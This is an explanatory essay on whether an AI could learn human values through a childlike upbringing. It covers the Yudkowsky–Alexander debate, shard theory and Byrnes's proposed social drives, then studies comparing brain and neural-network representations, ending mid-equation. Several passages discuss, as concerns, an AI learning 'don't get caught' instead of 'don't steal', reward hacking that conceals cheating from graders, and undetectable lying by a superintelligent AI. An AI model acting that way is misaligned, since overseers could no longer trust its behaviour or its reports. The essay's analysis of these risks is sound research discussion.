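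The economist Robin Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that treating a program like a child would not be enough, but asked whether a grown AI would still depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky said it would, in whatever way its programmers had designed the young AI to depend on that environment. If he is right, training could still matter a great deal.

### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

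Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, returned to the problem years later in a chatroom conversation. Alexander started with a child who is punished for stealing. The child may learn "don't steal", "don't get caught stealing", or a mixture. Most people end up with at least some real aversion to stealing, while a few learn only to avoid getting caught. Alexander asked why Yudkowsky expected AI systems to be like the few.

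Punishment alone can't determine whether a child learns "don't steal" or "don't get caught". The two rules differ only when nobody would notice the theft, and parents can't punish a theft they don't notice. If anything, the child's experience favors "don't get caught", because an unnoticed theft brings a cookie and no penalty. So most children must have an inductive bias toward "don't steal", which means something makes them prefer it to another rule that fits the same data. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because a grader can only penalize the cheating it detects.

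Yudkowsky thinks evolution gave children a "parts list" that includes the makings of sympathy, and that a decent upbringing assembles some of these parts into what we call morality. Even in humans, this doesn't always work. An AI would not have the parts, so he doesn't expect the same upbringing to produce the same result.

Alexander suggested an explanation that doesn't require any special mechanism. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "steal when it is safe", but is bad at judging when it is safe. The child keeps getting caught, settles on "never steal", and doesn't reconsider later. If he is right, developers might get the same effect by teaching an AI not to cheat while it is still too clumsy to get away with it.

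Yudkowsky granted that a child could learn never to press a red button this way, and never find out that pressing it is fine as long as you press a blue one too. But he thought humans surely have innate machinery for something as important as theft and getting caught. His evidence was the Soviet example, experimental psychology in general, and the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that any card with an even number on one side is red on the other, and the cards show 8, 3, red and brown. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card, but most people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, although the logic is the same. The usual explanation, which Yudkowsky accepts, is that people have built-in cheater detectors.

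Familiarity could also explain the result. People already know the rule about drinking, so they can rely on common sense instead of logic. Language models also reason better about familiar rules than about arbitrary ones, even though they have no evolutionary history of detecting cheats. They may have learned the pattern from human writing, but the task is at best weak evidence that humans evolved to reason this way.

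He explains sympathy in more detail. Our ancestors could already predict other people by imagining themselves in their place. Evolution only had to add a tendency to feel some of what they imagined, which is why we wince when someone drops a rock on their foot. Sympathy also makes it easier to work out what favors others would like, and doing favors brings benefits over a long life among the same people. Evolution tends to build local instincts of this kind because they are easy to reach by mutation. An animal that dislikes rotten food is much easier to produce than one that understands how rotten food reduces its number of offspring.

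Alexander then asked why engineers couldn't find out how evolution built human morality and give an AI the same design. Yudkowsky answered that gradient descent on a huge network would not produce anything like an evolved brain with a childhood, and that the data of a human life "ain't even formatted right for gradient descent". Alexander decided he had been mixing up evolution and childhood, which are separate learning processes in humans but happen together in AI.

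Alexander may have given up too soon. He had asked about a copy of the brain's design, and Yudkowsky's reply was about ordinary networks. If engineers built a system with a child's starting structure and learning rules, and then gave it a child's experiences, it would not matter that evolution had not produced it. It is still unknown whether anyone can work out the brain's design and write it down.

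### Seven and a half megabytes

Yudkowsky estimated how much information the innate part of a brain could contain. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, which makes two bits per pair:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

He then supposed that 90 percent of this is junk, leaving 75 megabytes, and that a tenth of the rest deals with wiring the brain, leaving 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome would have one bit of wiring information for roughly every 1.7 million synapses.

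Both percentages are guesses, but the main result doesn't depend on them. Even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. As Zador noted, that is far too little to specify a finished wiring diagram, so the rest of an adult brain's information has to come from growth and learning.

The 7.5-megabyte estimate rules out an inherited adult mind, but it leaves room for a long and detailed list of innate drives, since that much plain text would fill about a dozen novels. Reading DNA as computer code may also be a mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) rejects the common idea that the genome is a blueprint or an algorithm.

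Yudkowsky takes the small number as evidence that evolution and gradient descent work very differently. Everything innate had to pass through a bottleneck, one random mutation at a time, and each addition had to build on existing parts. Gradient descent directly adjusts a far larger number of weights and has no such bottleneck. He sees no reason to expect it to find the same solutions.

### What the genome cannot find

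Alex Turner and Quintin Pope start from the same fact and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Filan (2023), who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP, describes their shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. In this theory, a human value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that is formed by past rewards and activated in certain contexts.

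CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner worked, gives an example. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and your brain's reward center activates. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend time with this friend. After many such events, you have a friendship shard that pulls you toward your friend in similar situations, even though your genes contain nothing about the friend or about jokes.

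*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) argues that genes can't specify a reward for a particular thought because they can't predict where in the brain it will occur. Each brain forms its own concepts as it learns, and a given concept won't end up in the same brain cells in every person. The genome therefore can't contain a circuit that detects when you think someone has higher status than you, or when you are thinking about fiction instead of reality. Engineers have the same trouble finding a concept inside a trained neural network. Sensory nerve cells are in predictable places, so Turner accepts that there could be an innate detector for cute faces that connects to the eye and triggers a reward.

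Turner infers that the genome hard-codes only fairly simple machinery and that human values develop from it through learning. AI training also combines rewards with a general learning process, so on this view, how people acquire values is useful evidence about how AI systems might acquire them.

Yudkowsky and the shard theorists agree that the genome holds a compact recipe and that most of an adult mind develops later. They disagree about what the recipe contains. Yudkowsky thinks it includes many peculiar social tricks, which no one will reproduce by accident. Turner and Pope think it is mostly simple rewards and general learning, both of which an AI developer may be able to provide.

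*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory on the grounds that genes influence people's values. That influence is a problem for anyone who thinks only experience matters, but heritability doesn't show that any gene contains a value. It measures how much of the difference between people is associated with differences in their genes. Genes might affect how fast someone learns or how strongly they respond to a smile, which could lead to different values.

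Turner himself raises a more serious difficulty. If no innate circuit can detect and reward thoughts about people, why do people almost always care about each other? His essay leaves this unexplained. The location argument makes it unlikely that genes directly specify concern for others, but it does not show that ordinary rewards are enough to produce it.

### Octopuses, rocks and a chess program

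In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri puts even more weight on experience. He counts an AI's chips, gradient descent and architecture as its nature, and its training data and training procedure as its nurture. He expects nurture to matter more than nature once an AI is capable enough, because he thinks only a fairly small range of minds work well. For example, accurate image classifiers tend to develop similar detectors for curves. He thinks that because values consist of concepts, the same pressure to work well should make the values of successful minds similar too.

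Viteri imagines octopuses that have invented the kind of AI we have. They would have needed chip factories, worldwide trade and cooperation among huge numbers of octopuses, so he would expect them to have reasonably human values. He acknowledges that he has yet to show that large-scale cooperation leads to human values, since a civilization of paperclip makers might also cooperate very well. He also thinks the pressure toward good values may come too late. An AI could become powerful before it becomes wise, and later regret killing people as a teenager. He therefore sees alignment researchers as parents, whose job is to make sure that wisdom comes first.

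Byrnes objected that Viteri had assumed, without saying so, a learner suited to the upbringing. A loving family has no effect on a rock. When Viteri replied that he was talking about an AI, Byrnes described a program that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set and then plays against itself for ten years. It has the same home and parents as a child, but learns only chess. Most children play with others because they have an innate drive to play. An AI without that drive won't have a human-like childhood, and if programmers add the drive, they have supplied some of the AI's nature.

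Viteri replied that he had in mind something like GPT-4, which learns by predicting, and that play would help it predict its surroundings. Byrnes pointed out that a system trained to predict video of family life would learn to finish its mother's sentences rather than answer them. It would also learn to ignore any internal hunger signal, because its own hunger wouldn't help it predict the next frame of the video. Viteri answered that he was proposing a new setup in which the model also acts. He agreed that programmers have to design how the system interacts with its surroundings, but thought they could do so without specifying much.

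That concession narrows his claim a good deal. Data may well explain most of the differences among systems that already resemble GPT-4, but we can't infer from this how it would affect a very different learner. Viteri himself notes that the most competent AI systems all have nearly the same architecture, so the systems being compared differ much more in their training than in their architecture.

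In a fairer experiment, researchers would train several very different learners on the same material, and one learner on several kinds of material. They would then put each system in situations where cheating looks safe. If the results depend mostly on the material, that would support Viteri. If the same lessons produce "don't steal" in one design and "don't get caught" in another, that would support Yudkowsky. Shard theory needs a further test, in which an agent with only simple rewards, such as warmth and smiling faces, grows up among others. If it later helps someone who can neither see it nor reward it, simple rewards may be enough.

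### Building the drives first

Byrnes agrees with the shard theorists that much of the brain learns from scratch, and with Yudkowsky that a good upbringing works only if the learner has innate social machinery. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks engineers might be able to discover this machinery and build it into an AI. He is writing about a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that uses learning methods similar to the brain's.

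Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds up knowledge and skills during life. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares it to a neural network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem, centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies goals and rewards. When a hungry child eats, the steering subsystem sends a reward and the learning subsystem learns which thoughts and actions led to the food. He thinks every human motive starts this way, including compassion and the desire for justice.

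Even a network trained "from scratch" starts with some structure, because it has an architecture before training. According to a reply to *The heritability of human values*, innate rewards can also change with age, as when sex drive increases at puberty.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives several reasons for tracing motives to the steering subsystem. MuZero, a game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start pursuing a goal such as justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability, and Byrnes expects to see the same in humans. Many evolutionary psychologists disagree with him about the cortex, which they think has innate specialized modules. He rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because it suggests that the cortex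 starts life already trained.

If Byrnes is right, programmers of a brain-like AGI will have to write a reward function, the part of the program that determines what counts as good or bad for the system. He proposes that suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience would produce an AGI with good values. Programmers could leave out some human instincts, such as spite and the lust for power. In 2017, Jilk and colleagues similarly proposed working out human social instincts, installing them in an AI, and then raising it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably work once the instincts were installed, though he doubts it would be necessary.

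He expects childhood to matter less in the long run because a brain-like AGI would keep learning. People who move to a distant city as adults often drop their parents' habits for ones that suit them better. He still gives childhood some weight because different cultures produce adults with different moral ideas, severe neglect does lasting harm, and an AGI might take irreversible actions or change its own code while it still had its early values.

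The programme is at an early stage. In the conclusion to his series, Byrnes estimates that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none on what exactly it finds rewarding. He has since proposed a circuit for human social drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) builds on it with two kinds of reward:

- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
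- Approval Reward does the same when the friend is thinking about you, and develops into pride and a wish to live up to social norms.

Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous, since a powerful AI might maximize pleasure by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI respect what people want.

But Approval Reward brings back the problem of the stolen cookie. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could invent lies that nobody would discover, so fear of getting caught would not stop it. On reflection, he noticed that he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, yet hardly minds annoying people with an honest disagreement. He concludes that he mainly cares about being honest, as part of his self-image. He thinks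 such a motive can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. He also suspects that "coming across as honest" is easier for an AI to learn than honesty.

Turner's location problem also applies here. To reward an AI for someone's happiness, the reward function has to locate the AI's own learned concept of happiness. Byrnes doesn't have a solution he trusts. He leans toward having programmers search for the concept in the trained system and label it, but the label could become outdated as the system keeps learning.

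Byrnes next plans to study why people's personalities differ, including why some people turn out much more honest or caring than others. He is also interested in cluster B personality disorders, which include antisocial personality disorder. Whatever normally makes people nice to their friends and family seems to work differently in these cases, so studying them might help identify it. He has a sketch of two drives and a list of ways they could fail, but he has no complete plan, and no brain-like AGI exists to test the drives on.

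### What human text changes

Yudkowsky had hand-built programs in mind when he wrote in 2008. One that he criticized was a database with entries such as "apple is a fruit", in which the word "apple" connected to almost nothing. A language model connects the word to orchards, pies, worms and Isaac Newton, even though the model has never tasted an apple. Training on text has given it some of the machinery that he thought such programs lacked.

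His claim that programmers would have to write human-like reactions into an AI line by line has held up less well. He asked whether they were really going to craft the responses of a sullen teenager. Nobody did, but a language model can play a sullen teenager fairly convincingly, and can also write a child who warms to a kind teacher. It learned these patterns by predicting what people write. Training on human text can therefore supply conditional responses, resentful as readily as grateful ones, without evolution and without a programmer writing each one.

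An AI can know how people respond to kindness without being disposed to respond that way itself. According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly selects a character the AI has already learned to play, which is one way the knowledge could turn into behavior. Even if this is correct, a kind upbringing would work through the AI's knowledge of kind characters, whereas in a child it works through the child's drives.

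This makes it easier to accept Yudkowsky's more general premise that the same treatment can work differently on a different learner. Byrnes points out that pre-training turns observations directly into behavior, which he considers unlike anything in biology. Children imitate people they admire, and for their own reasons. A child says "I'm hungry" because their stomach is empty, while a language model writes it where a person probably would. Byrnes believes language models' kind of imitation helps explain why today's assistants mostly follow instructions sensibly, but he warns that the benefit won't carry over to a brain-like AGI, which would learn mainly from rewards. The same warning may apply to language models as reinforcement learning accounts for more of their behavior.

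The "don't steal" case has become harder to predict. Children may get their bias toward honesty from their genes, but a language model could get one from text, which is full of people who explain why stealing is wrong and also of people who steal when nobody is looking. Early experiments on teaching values during pre-training offer some evidence about which of these patterns a model adopts. Rewards later in training could still push the model toward concealment if the grader misses some of its cheating.

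An AI may not need a conscience like a child's to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives can be quite unlike ours as long as they lead to safe behavior in every situation where it actually has a chance to do serious harm. For example, an AI might refuse to steal for reasons no child has ever had. Developers would then need to find out whether those reasons hold when the AI thinks nobody is watching. A human upbringing would be only one way to try to instill them.

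## Do brains and neural networks learn the same representations?

If brains and neural networks encode knowledge in similar ways, the same training is more likely to suit both. Researchers can measure this similarity indirectly in two ways.

### Two ways to measure similarity

One way to compare brains and language models is to predict brain recordings from a model's activity. Volunteers read or listen to a story in a scanner, usually using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through slow changes in blood oxygen. Researchers run the same story through a language model and record the activity of its units. They then estimate the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the units' activity, fitting the weights on one part of the story and testing them on another. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity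 in the test part. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies, 22 of which used this method.

The other method compares similarity matrices, which are tables of how similar each pair of items is. Suppose people rate the similarity of each pair among a lizard, a dog and a leaf from 0 to 10, and we show the same three items to two tiny networks. Each network has one unit that responds to animals and one that responds to green. Both networks respond to the dog with (3, 0) and to the leaf with (0, 3), but Network A responds to the lizard with (3, 2) and Network B with (1, 3). To calculate how similar two items are for a network, we multiply their activities unit by unit and add the results. For the lizard and the dog in Network A, the similarity is 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 9.

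| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Lizard and leaf | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Dog and leaf | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network A ranks the three pairs in the same order as people, so its rank correlation with them is 1. Network B swaps the top two. If *d* is the difference in rank for each pair and *n* is the number of pairs, its correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

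The table also implies that people and Network A would pick the leaf as the odd one out, while Network B would pick the dog.

### What a high score can hide

Network A has a perfect score even though it treats the lizard as only somewhat more like the dog than the leaf, whereas people find it far more so. A spreadsheet with 9, 6 and 0 typed into it would also score 1, because the comparison shows what a system treats as similar but not how it produces those similarities.

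A model's success at predicting brain activity can mislead in less obvious ways. An influential 2021 study found that the language model GPT2-XL could account for all the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the three datasets used in that study. The original study had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbors from the same passage in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so recordings made close together are similar.

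Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about language that simply gives similar representations to sentences close together in time. On shuffled data, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT2-XL also did worse but stayed clearly above the baseline, so some of the similarity was real. Many other studies already hold out whole passages.

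A real correlation can also have a common cause. In one study, the number of tokens that reasoning models wrote before answering predicted how long people took on the same problems. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that this does not show that people and models reason alike. The two adding machines described earlier both take longer on 47 + 38 than on 4 + 3, and longer still on 512 + 467, so their times correlate even though their methods differ.

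Researchers can get better evidence by intervening. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that used a GPT-based model to find sentences predicted to strongly excite or suppress the brain's language areas. The sentences had those effects in new participants. The effects depended mostly on how surprising and how well formed the sentences were, and a system could track both without processing language as a brain does.

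### One map of the world?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and captions are like different shadows of the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure. Huh and colleagues expected this to extend to brains, which also have to infer the world's structure from sensory data. They noted that convergence is limited when inputs carry different information, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its color.

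"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did. It then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and its caption, it found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and counted how many matched. Better language models had more matches. One suggested reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general models are more likely to end up with similar ones.

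Later work has weakened this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. Some similarity scores rise with the number of units per layer, even for unrelated representations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of items to estimate the scores chance alone would produce. After they corrected for chance, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall similarity, but models still agreed on which items were neighbors.

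Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that this agreement goes deep. The original test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, so a vision model and a language model could pick the same neighbor just because nothing closer was available. With 15 million pairs, the share of matching neighbors fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Given a captioned photo of a car, for example, the vision model may pick a photo of a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbors in large collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

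Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the most recent models no longer followed the original trend, and their similarity to vision models leveled off. Longer captions increased the similarity, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) examined separately whether models agree on which items are related and whether they agree on how far apart those items are. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and checked which links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after correction for chance, but the trend was much weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match. People and Network A have the same kind of partial agreement about the lizard.

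The hypothesis therefore holds only in a modest form. Capable models have similar broad layouts of the world, with animals near animals and vehicles near vehicles, but differ in the details. Their resemblance to the brain may be similarly coarse. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) looked for dimensions, or patterns of activity, that many different vision networks share. These shared dimensions were also the most brain-like. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

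### Do better language models predict the brain better?

If language models and brains are converging on one representation, larger and better models should predict brain activity better. Several studies in López-Cardona and colleagues' review found that they do. In one, the prediction score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same amount.

But larger models also put more numbers into the linear formula, which can improve the fit by itself. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested this with untrained networks, which also made better predictions on most datasets as they got larger. Lin and colleagues then measured how much each trained model improved on an untrained one of the same size. That gain shrank as models grew, and on most datasets it reached zero at a few billion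 parameters.

Other results suggest an early plateau. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used brain recordings from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Models with about 14 billion parameters did not predict the listeners' brain activity consistently better than those with 7 billion. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a study that followed models through 300 billion tokens of training. The models' accuracy at predicting brain activity peaked at 2 to 8 billion tokens, then leveled off or declined. This accuracy tracked their command of linguistic form more than their ability to use language.

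One study in the review found that 100 million words of training, about as much language as a child hears, were nearly enough for the best score. However, Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that used shuffled data.

Reading times provide a separate test, since people spend longer on words they don't expect. For years, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that studies from about 2022 onward found the reverse. Oh and Linzen think this is because newer models store more facts and retain more of the text than people do. A model easily completes "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but many readers can't. It also has access to every earlier word in a long text, while readers forget. Consistent with this explanation, models fit human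 reading times better when researchers give them less training data or restrict their access to earlier words.

Some training clearly makes a language model more brain-like than a network with random weights. Beyond a certain point, though, improving at language does not seem to make the model more like a human reader, and it becomes less like one when judged by reading times.

### Mistakes that people do not make

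The best-known evidence for divergence comes from adversarial images. Changing a photo's pixels too slightly for people to notice can make a network that recognized a panda label it a gibbon. Networks trained to resist such attacks are closer to people. *MAME*, a study of images that look alike to people or to networks, cites evidence that changes designed to fool these networks can also alter what people see. Its experiments still found differences in early visual processing, such as the detection of simple patterns.

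Networks can also rely on texture where people rely on shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always called this image a cat, but standard image classifiers of the late 2010s usually labeled it an elephant. The gap has since narrowed a great deal. ViT-22B, a very large vision network that Google presented in 2023, classified such images by shape 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people.

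Current evidence is better for a less visible difference, in how networks group things. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked people and vision models to pick the odd one out of three images. When all three came from very different categories, a standard classifier chose the same image as most people only 36 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The best of the standard models reached 57 percent. Like Network B, the classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, color or background. Its uncertainty also correlated only weakly with how long people took to decide. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large models that handle both images and text, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly outperformed them. Adding language had not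 closed the gap by 2025, though newer models may have improved.

Language models sometimes differ from people by making fewer mistakes. Oh and Linzen note that people often accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" is singular, while language models are much less likely to make this kind of error. People also stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, but the models' predictions imply only mild difficulty. Making fewer mistakes is useful, but a model that does so is probably not processing sentences as a person does.

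*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for the brain responses that the language model GPT-2 XL predicts worst. These responses mostly involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Training the model further on those subjects improved its predictions. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and all the texts were stories, so the gap may be smaller or different in today's models.

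A model can have a high average score despite all of these differences. A critic commenting on the blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that a model of human vision should also reproduce specific findings about people, such as that they fill in their blind spot without noticing, miss large changes in a scene, and fall for illusions of size and color.

### Training networks to see as people do

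Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried to correct the way vision models group objects. They started with THINGS, a dataset in which people had picked the odd one out among images of 1,854 objects. Human judgments are expensive to collect, so they generated more with a "teacher", a large vision model whose representations they had adjusted to match the human choices, including how uncertain people were. They used the teacher's representations to sort the images of ImageNet, a standard photo collection, into clusters. They then drew sets of three images, two from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to estimate how people would judge each set. They trained several other vision models to reproduce these judgments.

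Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested their results against new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people, according to their 2024 preprint. When the items in a set came from very different categories, the retrained models matched the majority choice 66 to 69 percent of the time, more often than individual people did (62 percent). On finer distinctions within a category, the models matched it 59 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people.

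The retrained models were also better at ordinary tasks. When learning new categories from a single labeled example of each, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images. On a set of natural photos that networks tend to misclassify but people don't, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that copying human similarity judgments can help, but the students were also copying a strong vision model, which may account for part of the improvement. When a retrained model and an unaligned baseline disagreed, every participant sided more often with the retrained model, so the human judgments are a likely cause of the better grouping. The gains on ordinary tasks are best judged against students of the same teacher before it was adjusted to human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues also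 warn that human judgments vary between cultures and contain flaws that a technical system may be better off without.

Similar experiments with language have had mixed results. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained small language models to predict brain recordings badly while still predicting text well. Control models got the same training with the recordings in scrambled order. The BERT and Llama models trained to predict the recordings badly did worse than their controls across more than 200 language tests. The result for GPT-2 fell just short of statistical significance on one dataset and was inconsistent on the other. Training models to predict the recordings well improved their test results, especially on grammar and meaning.

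Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation of their result is that recordings of people reading contain information about grammar and meaning, so a model that discards whatever predicts the recordings also discards some of what it needs for the tests. López-Cardona and colleagues describe an attempt to train models on moral reasoning or on fMRI recordings of people making moral judgments. Neither method consistently improved brain prediction or performance on the task. Human data may help most when it corrects a specific weakness in the model, as with the lizard.

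### Similar results from different training

Chen and Bonner found their shared dimensions across vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. Similarly, when Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages of text for testing, transformers that read from left to right, like GPT-2, did not consistently predict brain activity better than recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that several kinds of network could match people's judgments of shapes, but the best match came in the last layer of one kind and in the middle layers of another.

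*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) says that training and architecture seem to have minimal influence on the final representation. Koepke's results make that claim too strong for fine details, but to the extent that it is true, we can't infer much about the training from the final representation. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports a related argument by Antonello and Huth, who think language models predict brain activity because models and brains share useful features, not because both predict the next word.

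The features that brains and networks share could come from the world, since any system that deals with animals benefits from grouping them together. They could also come from people, who took the photographs and wrote the captions and stories used in training. A network trained on this material learns about a world that people have already sorted into categories. Under either explanation, the shared features are much stronger evidence that brains and networks learn similar content than that they learn it in the same way.

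Muttenthaler's experiments show that more humanlike training doesn't always produce more humanlike representations. Among the models his team tested, those trained on Ecoset, a photo collection meant to be closer to what people see in everyday life, were very poor at matching human similarity judgments. The models that matched people best had learned from a huge number of odd-one-out puzzles answered by another network, which is not how children learn categories such as "animal".

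## Learning by watching and acting, as animals do

Two systems can encode the world in similar ways after learning about it differently, so anyone who wants machines to learn as animals do needs an argument about learning itself. Dupoux and colleagues offered one in March 2026. They object that engineers do much of the machine's learning for it by gathering and cleaning the data and by choosing and ordering the training stages. They propose a three-part architecture in which the machine would do this work itself. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides from moment to moment which of them should learn, and from what.

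### Watching, acting and switching

System A covers learning that needs no action, such as the way infants tune in to the sounds of their native language between six and twelve months. A "task generator" splits each piece of experience into an input and a target, and the system adjusts its parameters θ to predict the target from the input:

θ(best) = arg min E[*L*(*f*(*x*(in); θ), *x*(target))]

Here *f* is the network, *L* is the loss for one prediction, and E is the average over all the data. "Arg min" means the value of θ that makes this average smallest. Pre-training a language model is a special case. The input is the text so far, the target is the next token, and the loss is −ln *p*. For an infant, the input might be the sight of a ball rolling behind a sofa, and the target might be what comes out on the other side.

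System B covers trial and error. It looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that makes this sum as large as possible:

*J*(π) = E[Σ γ^*t* × *r*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))]

The sum runs over the time steps *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The reward *r* depends on the state of the world *s* and the action *a*. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 adds about 0.73 to the sum at step 3 and about 0.35 at step 10.

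Each system can reduce the other's weaknesses. System A can't choose what to look at next, and because it only watches, it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B can test causes, but it needs a huge number of attempts. A robot or an animated figure may have 200 to 300 independent ways to move, and even 200 joints with two positions each would allow about 10^60 postures. System A makes the search manageable by grouping similar sights and movements and by predicting the effects of actions, which lets System B plan. System B in turn gets better data for System A, since a child who turns her head or shakes a box chooses what she sees next.

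System M opens or closes the paths between the other two systems and a memory of past events. It does this using a few summary signals, without processing images or controlling muscles itself. Some of these signals are about the learning itself, such as surprise, confidence or how fast predictions are improving. Others come from the body, such as pain or tiredness, or from simple built-in detectors. For example, newborns prefer faces because they prefer a dark T shape on a white background. Evolution could build in a detector like that without having to locate any learned concept in the brain.

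### A toddler with a new toy

Suppose a toddler finds a box with a crank that opens the lid. System A can't predict well what the box will do, so System M passes the surprise to System B as a reward for exploring. The toddler bangs the box, shakes it and pulls at the lid. The lid stays shut, but System A learns what the box does when someone hits it.

After a few minutes her predictions stop improving. Another child picks up the box, and System M, which prioritizes faces and other people, directs her attention there. System A learns that a hand grips the crank, the crank turns, and the lid opens. She still can't repeat the sequence right away, because she has only watched someone else's arm and must work out how to move her own. Roboticists call this the retargeting problem. She can aim for the same result using any movement that works, or she can learn which of her own movements correspond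 to the ones she saw. Either way, System B has to practice while System A predicts which attempts will come close.

If a parent now points at the crank and says "turn it", System M detects the pointing and eye contact, and gives the lesson extra weight if the child trusts the parent. During her nap, it can block signals from her senses and to her muscles while the other systems practice on memories. Something like this happens in rats, whose place cells replay recent routes at high speed during rest and sleep.

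Engineers have already built parts of this. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, learns a model of its game and plans with it. Robot developers often avoid the retargeting problem by having a person operate the robot's own arms during the demonstration, which works but takes a lot of human work for every new skill. Developers of language models run a long stage of prediction and then a separate stage of reinforcement learning, in an order the model can't change. Nobody has built a System M that does all the switching, and Dupoux and colleagues call their own version a conceptual sketch.

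### Evolution as an outer loop

The three systems depend on one another from the start. System A needs the data that actions produce, System B needs System A's predictions to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals don't face this problem at birth because evolution has given them a working start. Dupoux and colleagues want to copy that arrangement with two nested loops:

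φ(next) = arg min *F*(*A*(0) … *A*(*K*), *B*(0) … *B*(*K*))

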